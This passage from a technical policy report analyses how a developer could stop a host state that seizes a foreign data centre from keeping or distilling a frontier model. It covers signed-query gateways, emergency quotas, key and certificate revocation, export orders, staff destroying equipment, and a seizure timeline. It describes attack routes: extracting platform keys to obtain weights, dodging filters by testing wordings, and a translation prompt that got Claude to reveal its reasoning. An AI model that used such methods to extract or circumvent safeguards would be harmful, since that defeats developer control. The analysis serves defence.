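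Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, also argues that distillation is not theft of the model, because the distiller never sees the weights or the source code. American copyright does not protect text that an AI system writes without enough human involvement, and patents do not fit because collecting answers does not copy a patented method. Trade secret law requires the owner to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Sokhansanj says distillers probably break the law when they use false identities and other tricks to get access. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the campaigns intellectual property theft at scale, although it acknowledges disagreement about how much they help.

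Sokhansanj concedes that the case would be different if distillers obtained full private reasoning or token probabilities, but in July 2026 saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic's September report weakens that part of the argument. According to Сизов, those running the campaigns got Claude to reveal its reasoning, in one case by asking it to translate its earlier working notes into Japanese.

After a seizure, the host needs no false accounts, and it may have passed a law that permits the takeover. It still matters to the developer whether the host gets the weights or only the model's answers, because a host with the weights can run the original model indefinitely and retrain it to remove its refusals. If the host gets only answers, it has to build an imitation, which will probably fall behind as the developer releases better models.

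### Requests signed abroad

The measures that exposed the 2026 campaigns would mostly fail in a seized building. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, payment methods and patterns across many accounts, and could ban the accounts it found. Once the host has cut its links to the developer, the developer can see none of this evidence. Any limit on queries has to be part of the enclave's measured software, which the host cannot change without losing the key at the next attestation.

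The strictest limit would be to answer only questions that a gateway outside the country has signed. It could work like this:

1. A customer sends a question to the gateway, which checks the account.
2. The gateway signs the question together with a number it uses only once, the public key of one enclave, the customer's public key and an expiry time one minute away.
3. The enclave checks the signature, the expiry time and whether it has seen the number before.
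4. The enclave answers once and encrypts the answer with the customer's key.

If the host cuts the links, the last signed questions expire within a minute and the enclave has nothing more to answer. The lease may have 23 hours left, but the host can use that time only to attack the enclave's memory. The host cannot replay an old question because the enclave stores its number. A restart would clear the stored numbers, but it would also give the enclave a new public key, and the old questions name the previous one. The host can still discard questions or delay them until they expire, but that only interrupts the service.

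The broker could send the time with each lease renewal, and the enclave could count forward from it with its protected counter to check whether a question has expired. Without an expiry time, a host could pass millions of questions through the gateway before the seizure, hold back the signed copies, and use them after cutting the links.

While the links are up, the host can still query the model as a customer, but its position is roughly that of the resellers' customers in 2026. The gateway can inspect its queries, compare its accounts and cut it off. A government might refuse to send its ministries' queries through a foreign gateway. The gateway could instead sign a hash of each query without receiving the text, but the developer would lose the evidence in the wording.

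Delay is a minor objection. A round trip between Abu Dhabi and the eastern United States takes little more than a tenth of a second over optical fibre, while each 2,000-token answer in Asad and Grunseid's test took about 45 seconds. Reliability is the serious problem, because every cable fault stops the service within a minute, however long the lease is.

### A small allowance for emergencies

A quota could keep some local service going. While the links worked, the enclave would require signed questions. After losing contact, it would accept unsigned ones from approved local customers, up to a fixed total.

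That total has to be much smaller than normal use. With an allowance of 150,000 answers per server, enough for a busy day, the 100 servers could give a seizer 15 million answers, nearly as many as all three February campaigns combined. An emergency quota of 1,000 answers per server would limit the total to 100,000, below the DeepSeek figure. The enclave should count tokens too, because a seizer would otherwise ask for the longest possible answers.

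The host must also be unable to reset the count. The enclave can keep the count in memory if every restart needs the remote broker's permission, but if the key is sealed on disk, the enclave also needs a counter outside the host's reach. If each server has its own share of the total, the host cannot increase that total by cutting the connections between servers.

The host can use up the quota and leave a hospital with no answers. The developer could reserve part of the quota for questions signed with the hospital's own key, but a government that controls the country can probably get that key too. Any answers available to local users during a cutoff are therefore also available to the host, so the quota should be no larger than the number of answers the developer is willing to let the host have.

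### Hidden probabilities and filters

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. The full list gives a second model much more to learn from than the chosen token does. The original form of distillation trains the second model to match those probabilities, which Interconnects says is impossible with commercial services because they don't reveal enough. The enclave's software can also withhold the probabilities, and cutting the links does not weaken this protection because it needs no connection.

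A host with plenty of time can estimate some of the model's token probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model starts its answer with a particular token 30% of the time, 10,000 attempts will usually give that figure to within one percentage point. But those attempts measure the probabilities for only one position in one answer, so the method is far too slow for building a large dataset.

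Withholding the model's reasoning may help more. natolambert considers answers without it very hard to train on. The software can remove the reasoning from what it sends out, but the right prompt may get the model to repeat it in an answer. A developer that discovers such a prompt would normally add a defence within days. It cannot update an enclave that the host has cut off, so the prompt will keep working there until the lease expires.

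Filters inside the enclave have the same weakness. They can check for questions that resemble distillation attempts, and the host cannot hide a question from them because the model has to process it. But a single question often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In a seized building, the host can divide such questions among 100 servers and invent as many users as it likes. It can also try different wordings until one passes, without risking a ban.

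The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful to them. But their advisory notes that the Chinese companies check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. In a cut-off enclave, a doctor wrongly flagged as a distiller could also get a deliberately worse answer, and the developer would have no way to notice and correct the error.

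| Defence | Does it work after the links are cut? | What the host can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions signed abroad | Yes; answers stop within about a minute | Discard or delay questions |
| Emergency quota | Yes, if a restart cannot reset it | Use the whole quota itself |
| Withheld probabilities | Yes | Estimate a few of them by repeating questions |
| Withheld reasoning | Partly | Trick the model into revealing it |
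| Filters | Partly; the developer cannot update them | Test wordings until one gets through |

Combining signed questions with a small emergency quota seems best, because neither measure requires recognising a question's purpose. RAND's *Model Extraction* also lists access controls and query limits as safeguards against copying a model by asking it questions. Filters are more useful at the gateway, where the developer can compare accounts and update the rules.

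### One inventor's draft on release control

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a more general way to enforce such quotas. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. Das, the sole author, is an independent inventor, and the IETF has not endorsed the proposal. According to *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (Das, 2026), Das has applied for a patent on the underlying ideas, and no claims have been granted so far.

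The draft separates calculating a piece of sensitive information from permission to release it. In its main example, a customer may receive 100 answers that include detailed token probabilities:

1. The model calculates the probabilities, but the system holds them inside the protected environment.
2. A protected check compares the request with the customer's permission and the number of releases so far.
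3. If that number is 99, the system raises it to 100 before releasing anything, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the last place.
4. It creates a permission for this one release, tied to the model, the type of information and the recipient.
5. A final checkpoint verifies the permission and lets the information out.

The system returns nothing for request 101, even if the customer restores an older copy of the software in which the count was 20, because the protected count stays at 100. If any check fails, the system withholds the information. Das also requires the same decision for every other way information can leave, including debugging tools and direct transfers between GPUs. A developer writing an emergency quota could use these rules as a checklist, particularly the one about simultaneous requests.

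The draft offers much less protection against distillation from ordinary answers. Das acknowledges that most known campaigns used only such answers and that the design does not stop them. The design also assumes that the attacker does not control the hardware that enforces its rules, and Das accepts that someone with physical access to a GPU can generally bypass those rules.

The developer can cancel unused permissions by moving to a new "security epoch", a version number that each permission must match. Das sets no limit on how long that change may take to reach a running system, and an enclave whose link has been cut would not receive it. The system also cannot recall information it has already released. Das has tested only a small software version, written in Python with an ordinary database, and reports no measurements from a system serving a large model.

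## What each revocation lever reaches

Revocation works after a seizure only if the host still needs something from outside the building, such as a key, a lease renewal or a signed question. The developer controls most of these through its key broker and gateway. Chip makers control the certificates and firmware that attestation relies on. Governments license exports and can order a developer to withdraw a model. People in the building can switch off or break the machines.

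### Five levers on the developer's own servers

The developer can use any of its five levers within seconds of deciding to. Disabling the data key stops all further releases of the key, but under NVIDIA's design it doesn't affect a running enclave until the enclave restarts. If there are leases, the broker should also check the key's status at each renewal, so that disabling the key ends the leases too.

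The developer should block new key releases before it refuses any renewals. Refusing renewal stops running enclaves, but if new releases are still allowed, an enclave could restart, request the key again and have it back a few minutes later.

Striking chips from the enrolment list blocks both releases and renewals for those machines, whether the developer removes one server or the whole site.

Withdrawing approval of a software version stops every enclave that runs it, in every country. That is appropriate for a security flaw, but after a seizure in Abu Dhabi it would also shut down unaffected servers elsewhere. The developer could avoid this by building a separate image for each site and withdrawing approval for one site at a time. Putting a different site name in each image is enough to change its measurement.

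If the developer stops signing questions, service ends within about a minute, but the weights stay in memory until the leases run out.

It would make sense to prepare a single command that pulls all these levers for one site in the right order. One authorised person should be able to issue it, because the developer can reverse a mistaken shutdown the same day. Restoring service should need two people, preferably in different countries, because a mistaken restoration could give the key to whoever seized the site.

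### Certificates and firmware versions

A chip maker revokes a certificate by publishing a signed notice that verifiers should no longer trust it. The chip doesn't change and can keep signing reports with the same key. Revocation takes effect only when a verifier reads the notice and acts on it.

Intel and AMD publish revocation lists, which a verifier downloads and searches. Intel also publishes signed files that give the security status of each firmware level, so it can mark a genuine chip as out of date without revoking its certificate. NVIDIA runs an online service that gives the signed revocation status of one certificate at a time. A maker can also revoke an intermediate certificate, but this would reject every chip whose certificate depends on it, including chips that belong to innocent customers.

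Each revocation list or status response includes the date the next one is due, and a verifier can normally rely on its stored copy until then. For Intel's files, that period is typically about 30 days. If Intel revoked a certificate the day after a broker downloaded a 30-day list, the broker could go on accepting the chip for another 29 days. The developer can set a stricter rule, such as refusing any status more than a day old, but an outage at the chip maker would then stop renewals as well.

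A host that controls the broker can edit its software to skip the revocation check, or keep an old revocation list and set the clock back. If the broker runs in an enclave that the host cannot edit, the host can still block new lists. The enclave could refuse to work after 30 days without a new list, but the host could erase that deadline by restarting the enclave.

Even with a remote broker, certificate revocation adds little for the developer whose site the host has seized, because the developer can remove the chips from its own list faster and without anyone's agreement. The chip maker may also hesitate to revoke the certificates, since the chips are still genuine and may never have leaked a secret. Revocation helps other developers more, because a host that extracts a platform key could use it to deceive any broker that accepts any genuine chip without checking it against a list, and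 only the maker can warn all of those brokers at once.

Raising the minimum firmware version is a weaker lever against a seizure. An AMD processor's version combines separate numbers for the bootloader, the enclave firmware and the microcode, and a verifier obtains a certificate for that exact combination from AMD's service. If the developer raises its minimum, enclaves on older firmware fail at their next renewal, but the host can install the update. Shen and Qin note that operators can load some AMD firmware while the server is running, so the host may not need to restart.

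A host that has extracted a Milan chip's root seed can forge a report for whichever version the developer demands, but the report still needs a matching certificate from AMD. In principle, AMD could refuse to issue the seized chips certificates for later versions, and developers everywhere could then require one of those versions. This would fail if the host had already downloaded the certificate it needed.

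### Orders, licences and contracts

A legal order can quickly take a model away from its users, as the US government showed in June 2026. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not filter users by nationality in real time, according to Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), so it disabled both models for everybody. Fortune reported that it did so late the same day. Anthropic's other models remained available.

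The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

The order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to comply. At the hypothetical facility, an order would have been no faster than the developer's own levers, and a host that discarded the broker's refusals would still have had up to 24 hours. An order after a seizure is therefore mainly useful for overruling a developer that hesitates for commercial reasons.

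The June order also applied so widely that it would have ended service at a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which serves mostly foreign nationals, even without a seizure. A host that heard about such an order while its enclaves still had 23 hours left would have a reason to cut the links and use the remaining time. If a future order also covered the key service, the developer might have to exclude foreign employees who knew how to run it.

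Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, discussed the order's export controls as "unprecedented". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called them an escalation and told companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Those would let a developer comply with a similar order without cutting off everybody, though customers abroad would still lose service.

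Cody thinks the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while other models offered comparable abilities. That may be right, but Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards, so the government could say it got what it wanted. The episode is better evidence of how quickly an order takes effect than of how long it can be sustained.

The rules that followed are still unclear. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that in August the administration finalised a framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it, and calls the framework voluntary in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A host government would want to know that before its ministries came to depend on these models.

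Withdrawing an export licence for chips takes effect much more slowly. It can block new deliveries and spare parts, but it does not remove the machines already in the building. Suppose the facility has 100 servers, 5% of its chips fail each year, and the host can buy no replacements. By moving working parts between machines, the host could keep about 95 servers complete after one year and 77 after five. The enclaves would have stopped long before then, but the host could use those servers for other models, including a stolen one.

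Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, objects that withdrawing a licence is expensive and politically difficult, and happens only after the damage is done. Chavez also warns that the host state's sovereignty over the buildings may override American influence, whatever the original agreement intended. Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft has a route outside the Emirati courts. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement. Penalties may deter a company that wants to keep doing business abroad, but once a state has copied a model, arbitration cannot undo that.

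### Destroying equipment, and the aircraft on Hainan

People in the building can stop an enclave even after the host has cut its links, but it is doubtful that they will do it well under pressure. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with secret equipment on board. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* records that China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and that the two governments disagreed over China's right to inspect the aircraft.

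The crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing, and about 26 more before leaving the aircraft. The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team's official review, *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, concluded that this was enough time to throw all the sensitive material overboard. The crew threw out most of the encryption keys but left behind computers and a large amount of technical data. The Intercept (2017), which published the review, quoted the historian Jeffrey Richelson's view that the intelligence loss may not have been seismic.

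The review blamed poor training above all. Only one crew member had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had no training in it. The aircraft had no shredders, so the crew used its fire axe, a dull hatchet about 40 centimetres long. They mostly hit screens and controls, which were easy to reach, and left the tougher signal processors undamaged. Someone used the metal box of encryption keys as a hammer. It burst open, and the crew lost time gathering up what fell out.

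Staff in a seized data centre could easily make similar mistakes. Smashing cables and screens would leave the weights in GPU memory and the platform keys in the chips. If destroying a chip took three minutes, including opening the server, ten people would need five hours to destroy 1,000. Cutting power to the whole facility is much faster, and the decrypted weights soon fade from memory.

With a remote broker, staff should cut the power first and may not need to destroy anything. If the alarm was false, the developer can release the key again and the servers can restart. With sealed keys or a local key store, staff would also have to destroy the processors or the store, because the host could otherwise restart the machines. Ten people could destroy the facility's 200 processors in about an hour if each processor took one person three minutes, but soldiers are unlikely to give them that long.

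They also need to keep one way of contacting the developer until the end. While destroying equipment, the EP-3's crew cut the power to a secure radio, which erased its frequencies. They had also destroyed the written copy, so they could send their last message after landing only because one of them remembered the frequency. The review recommended telling crews which radios to leave until last. A data centre's emergency plan should likewise tell staff to leave a satellite telephone until last.

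The squadron's emergency plan put the crew's safety ahead of destruction. A civilian employer can hardly ask its staff to take more risk than that, especially local staff who will still live in the country afterwards. The developer should therefore keep the weights safe even if staff destroy nothing.

A developer should keep a record, outside the host country, of every model version, sealed key and encrypted copy in the data centre, so that it knows what it has lost if the host seizes the building. The EP-3's inventory was so incomplete that investigators learned of some classified material only when they recovered the aircraft.

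### The levers and their targets

The table assumes a remote broker, no sealed keys, and 24-hour leases that enclaves renew every hour. The broker checks the key's status, the chips, the software and the firmware at each renewal. In every row, a running enclave that loses its link to the broker stops within 24 hours because its lease expires. "None" means the lever does not stop it sooner.

| Lever | Encrypted disk | Switched-off server | Running enclave, link up | Running enclave, link cut | Readable copy of the weights | Distilled model |
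| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer disables the key | Broker will not release the key for it | Gets no key | Stops at next renewal | None | None | None |
| Developer refuses renewal | None | None | Stops at next renewal | None | None | None |
| Developer strikes the chips | Those chips cannot get its key | Gets no key | Stops at next renewal | None | None | None |
| Developer withdraws software approval | That software cannot get its key | Gets no key for that version | Stops at next renewal | None | None | None |
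| Developer stops signing questions | None | Can restart but not answer | Stops answering in about a minute | Stops answering in about a minute | None | None |
| Chip maker revokes certificates | Those chips cannot get its key | Gets no key once the broker knows | Stops at first renewal after the broker knows | None | None | None |
| Chip maker raises minimum firmware | None | Gets no key until updated | Stops at next renewal unless updated | None | None | None |
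| Government withdraws export licences | None | Harder to repair | Harder to repair | Harder to repair | Fewer chips to run it on | Fewer chips to train and run it on |
| Government orders the model withdrawn | Acts through the developer | Acts through the developer | Acts through the developer | None | None | None |
| Staff cut power or destroy equipment | Destroys that copy only | Can destroy its chips | Stops at once | Stops at once | Destroys copies in the building | Destroys copies in the building |

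"Stops at next renewal" assumes that the refusal reaches the enclave. If the host discards it, the enclave has until its lease runs out.

The limit on readable copies also applies to models whose developers publish them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once the weights are public, though export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a stolen model, the supply of advanced chips is probably one such chokepoint. A shortage would limit how many users the host could serve, but in this facility a single server can run the whole model.

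### Why a new key does not help

A developer that discovers a leaked key may want to encrypt the weights again under a new one. Re-encrypting 500 gigabytes is quick, but it produces a second file and leaves the first as it was:

old file = Encrypt(old key, weights)

new file = Encrypt(new key, weights)

A host with the old file and the old key can still decrypt the weights, because nobody has to approve a decryption.

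Changing only the second key, which encrypts the data key in the key management system, does even less. The data key and the file it decrypts stay the same.

After the EP-3 landed, the United States replaced all the encryption keys on board within 15 hours, except one for the GPS satellite system. The military normally changed most of those keys daily. Replacing them helped because the military sends new messages every day, and the old keys could not open messages encrypted under the new ones. A model's weights are more like a single long message that the developer has already sent to the building, so new keys can protect the next model but not the one already there.

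Re-encryption helps if the thief has the key but not the encrypted weights. If an intruder steals the data key from the developer's office but has no access to any data centre, the developer can replace the encrypted weights everywhere and delete the old files, including backups, before the intruder reaches one. A host that has seized the data centre already has the old file and may have copied it months earlier.

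The EP-3 review contains a similar lesson about design. Losing the encryption equipment did little damage because its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture some of it. The intelligence equipment had no such protection because everyone had assumed that crews would destroy it in time. The reviewers suggested, among other remedies, encrypting laptops so that a captured one would be useless. A remote broker protects weights on disk in the same way, but a running enclave still holds them in readable form.

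### One seizure, hour by hour

Suppose the host cuts every link to the hypothetical facility at noon. The broker is abroad, leases last 24 hours and are renewed hourly, and users do not need signed questions. All 100 servers share one data key. In the first scenario, the host has extracted no secrets from the hardware.

In the second version, the host has already extracted the platform key of a processor in server 37. At 01:00 that night, the host switches the server off and sends the broker a forged request in the server's name. The broker holds the request for an hour, as it does for any recently active chip, and then releases the weight key.

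| Time | Intact hardware | One platform key already extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:00 | 100 servers work normally | The host obtains the data key and decrypts the weights |
| 12:00 | The host cuts the links; all 100 enclaves keep running | The host cuts the links; 99 enclaves keep running, and it has a readable copy |
| 12:02 | The broker has missed three renewals and blocks new releases | The same, ten hours too late |
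| 18:00 | The developer concludes that this is a seizure, disables the key and strikes all 1,000 chips | The same, with no effect on the copy |
| 20:00 | The host reconnects and restarts one server; the broker refuses it the key, leaving 99 | The host has no need to ask for the key |
| 11:00 next day | The first leases run out | The first leases run out |
| 11:30 | About half the enclaves have stopped | About half the enclaves have stopped |
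| 12:00 | The last lease runs out | The last lease runs out, and the host can run its copy on all 100 servers |

If the hardware is intact, the host has encrypted disks, working chips and the answers it collected, perhaps 24 million at the faster speed measured on comparable servers. It may also have frozen some enclaves with the weights still in memory. If every question had needed a signature, the answers would have stopped at about 12:01.

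Once the host has the extracted key, the leases barely matter. The host can switch off confidential mode, load the readable weights onto the same GPUs and use the model to answer questions for as long as the hardware lasts. It can start doing this on some of the servers before the enclaves stop.

The outcome depends heavily on when the host extracts the platform key. If it succeeds at 15:00, three hours after cutting the links, it has to reconnect to the broker and send a forged request for the data key. That request fails because the broker has been blocking releases since 12:02. If the developer had left releases open until it made its decision at 18:00, the host would have had three hours to obtain the data key.

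Blocking releases automatically after a few missed renewals is therefore well worth doing. It does almost no harm while the links are down, because no genuine request can arrive then. But after an ordinary cable fault, any server that restarted during the outage has to wait for a person to approve its key. At about one restart a day, this is a minor burden in this facility, but after a power cut all 100 servers could be waiting for the same person.
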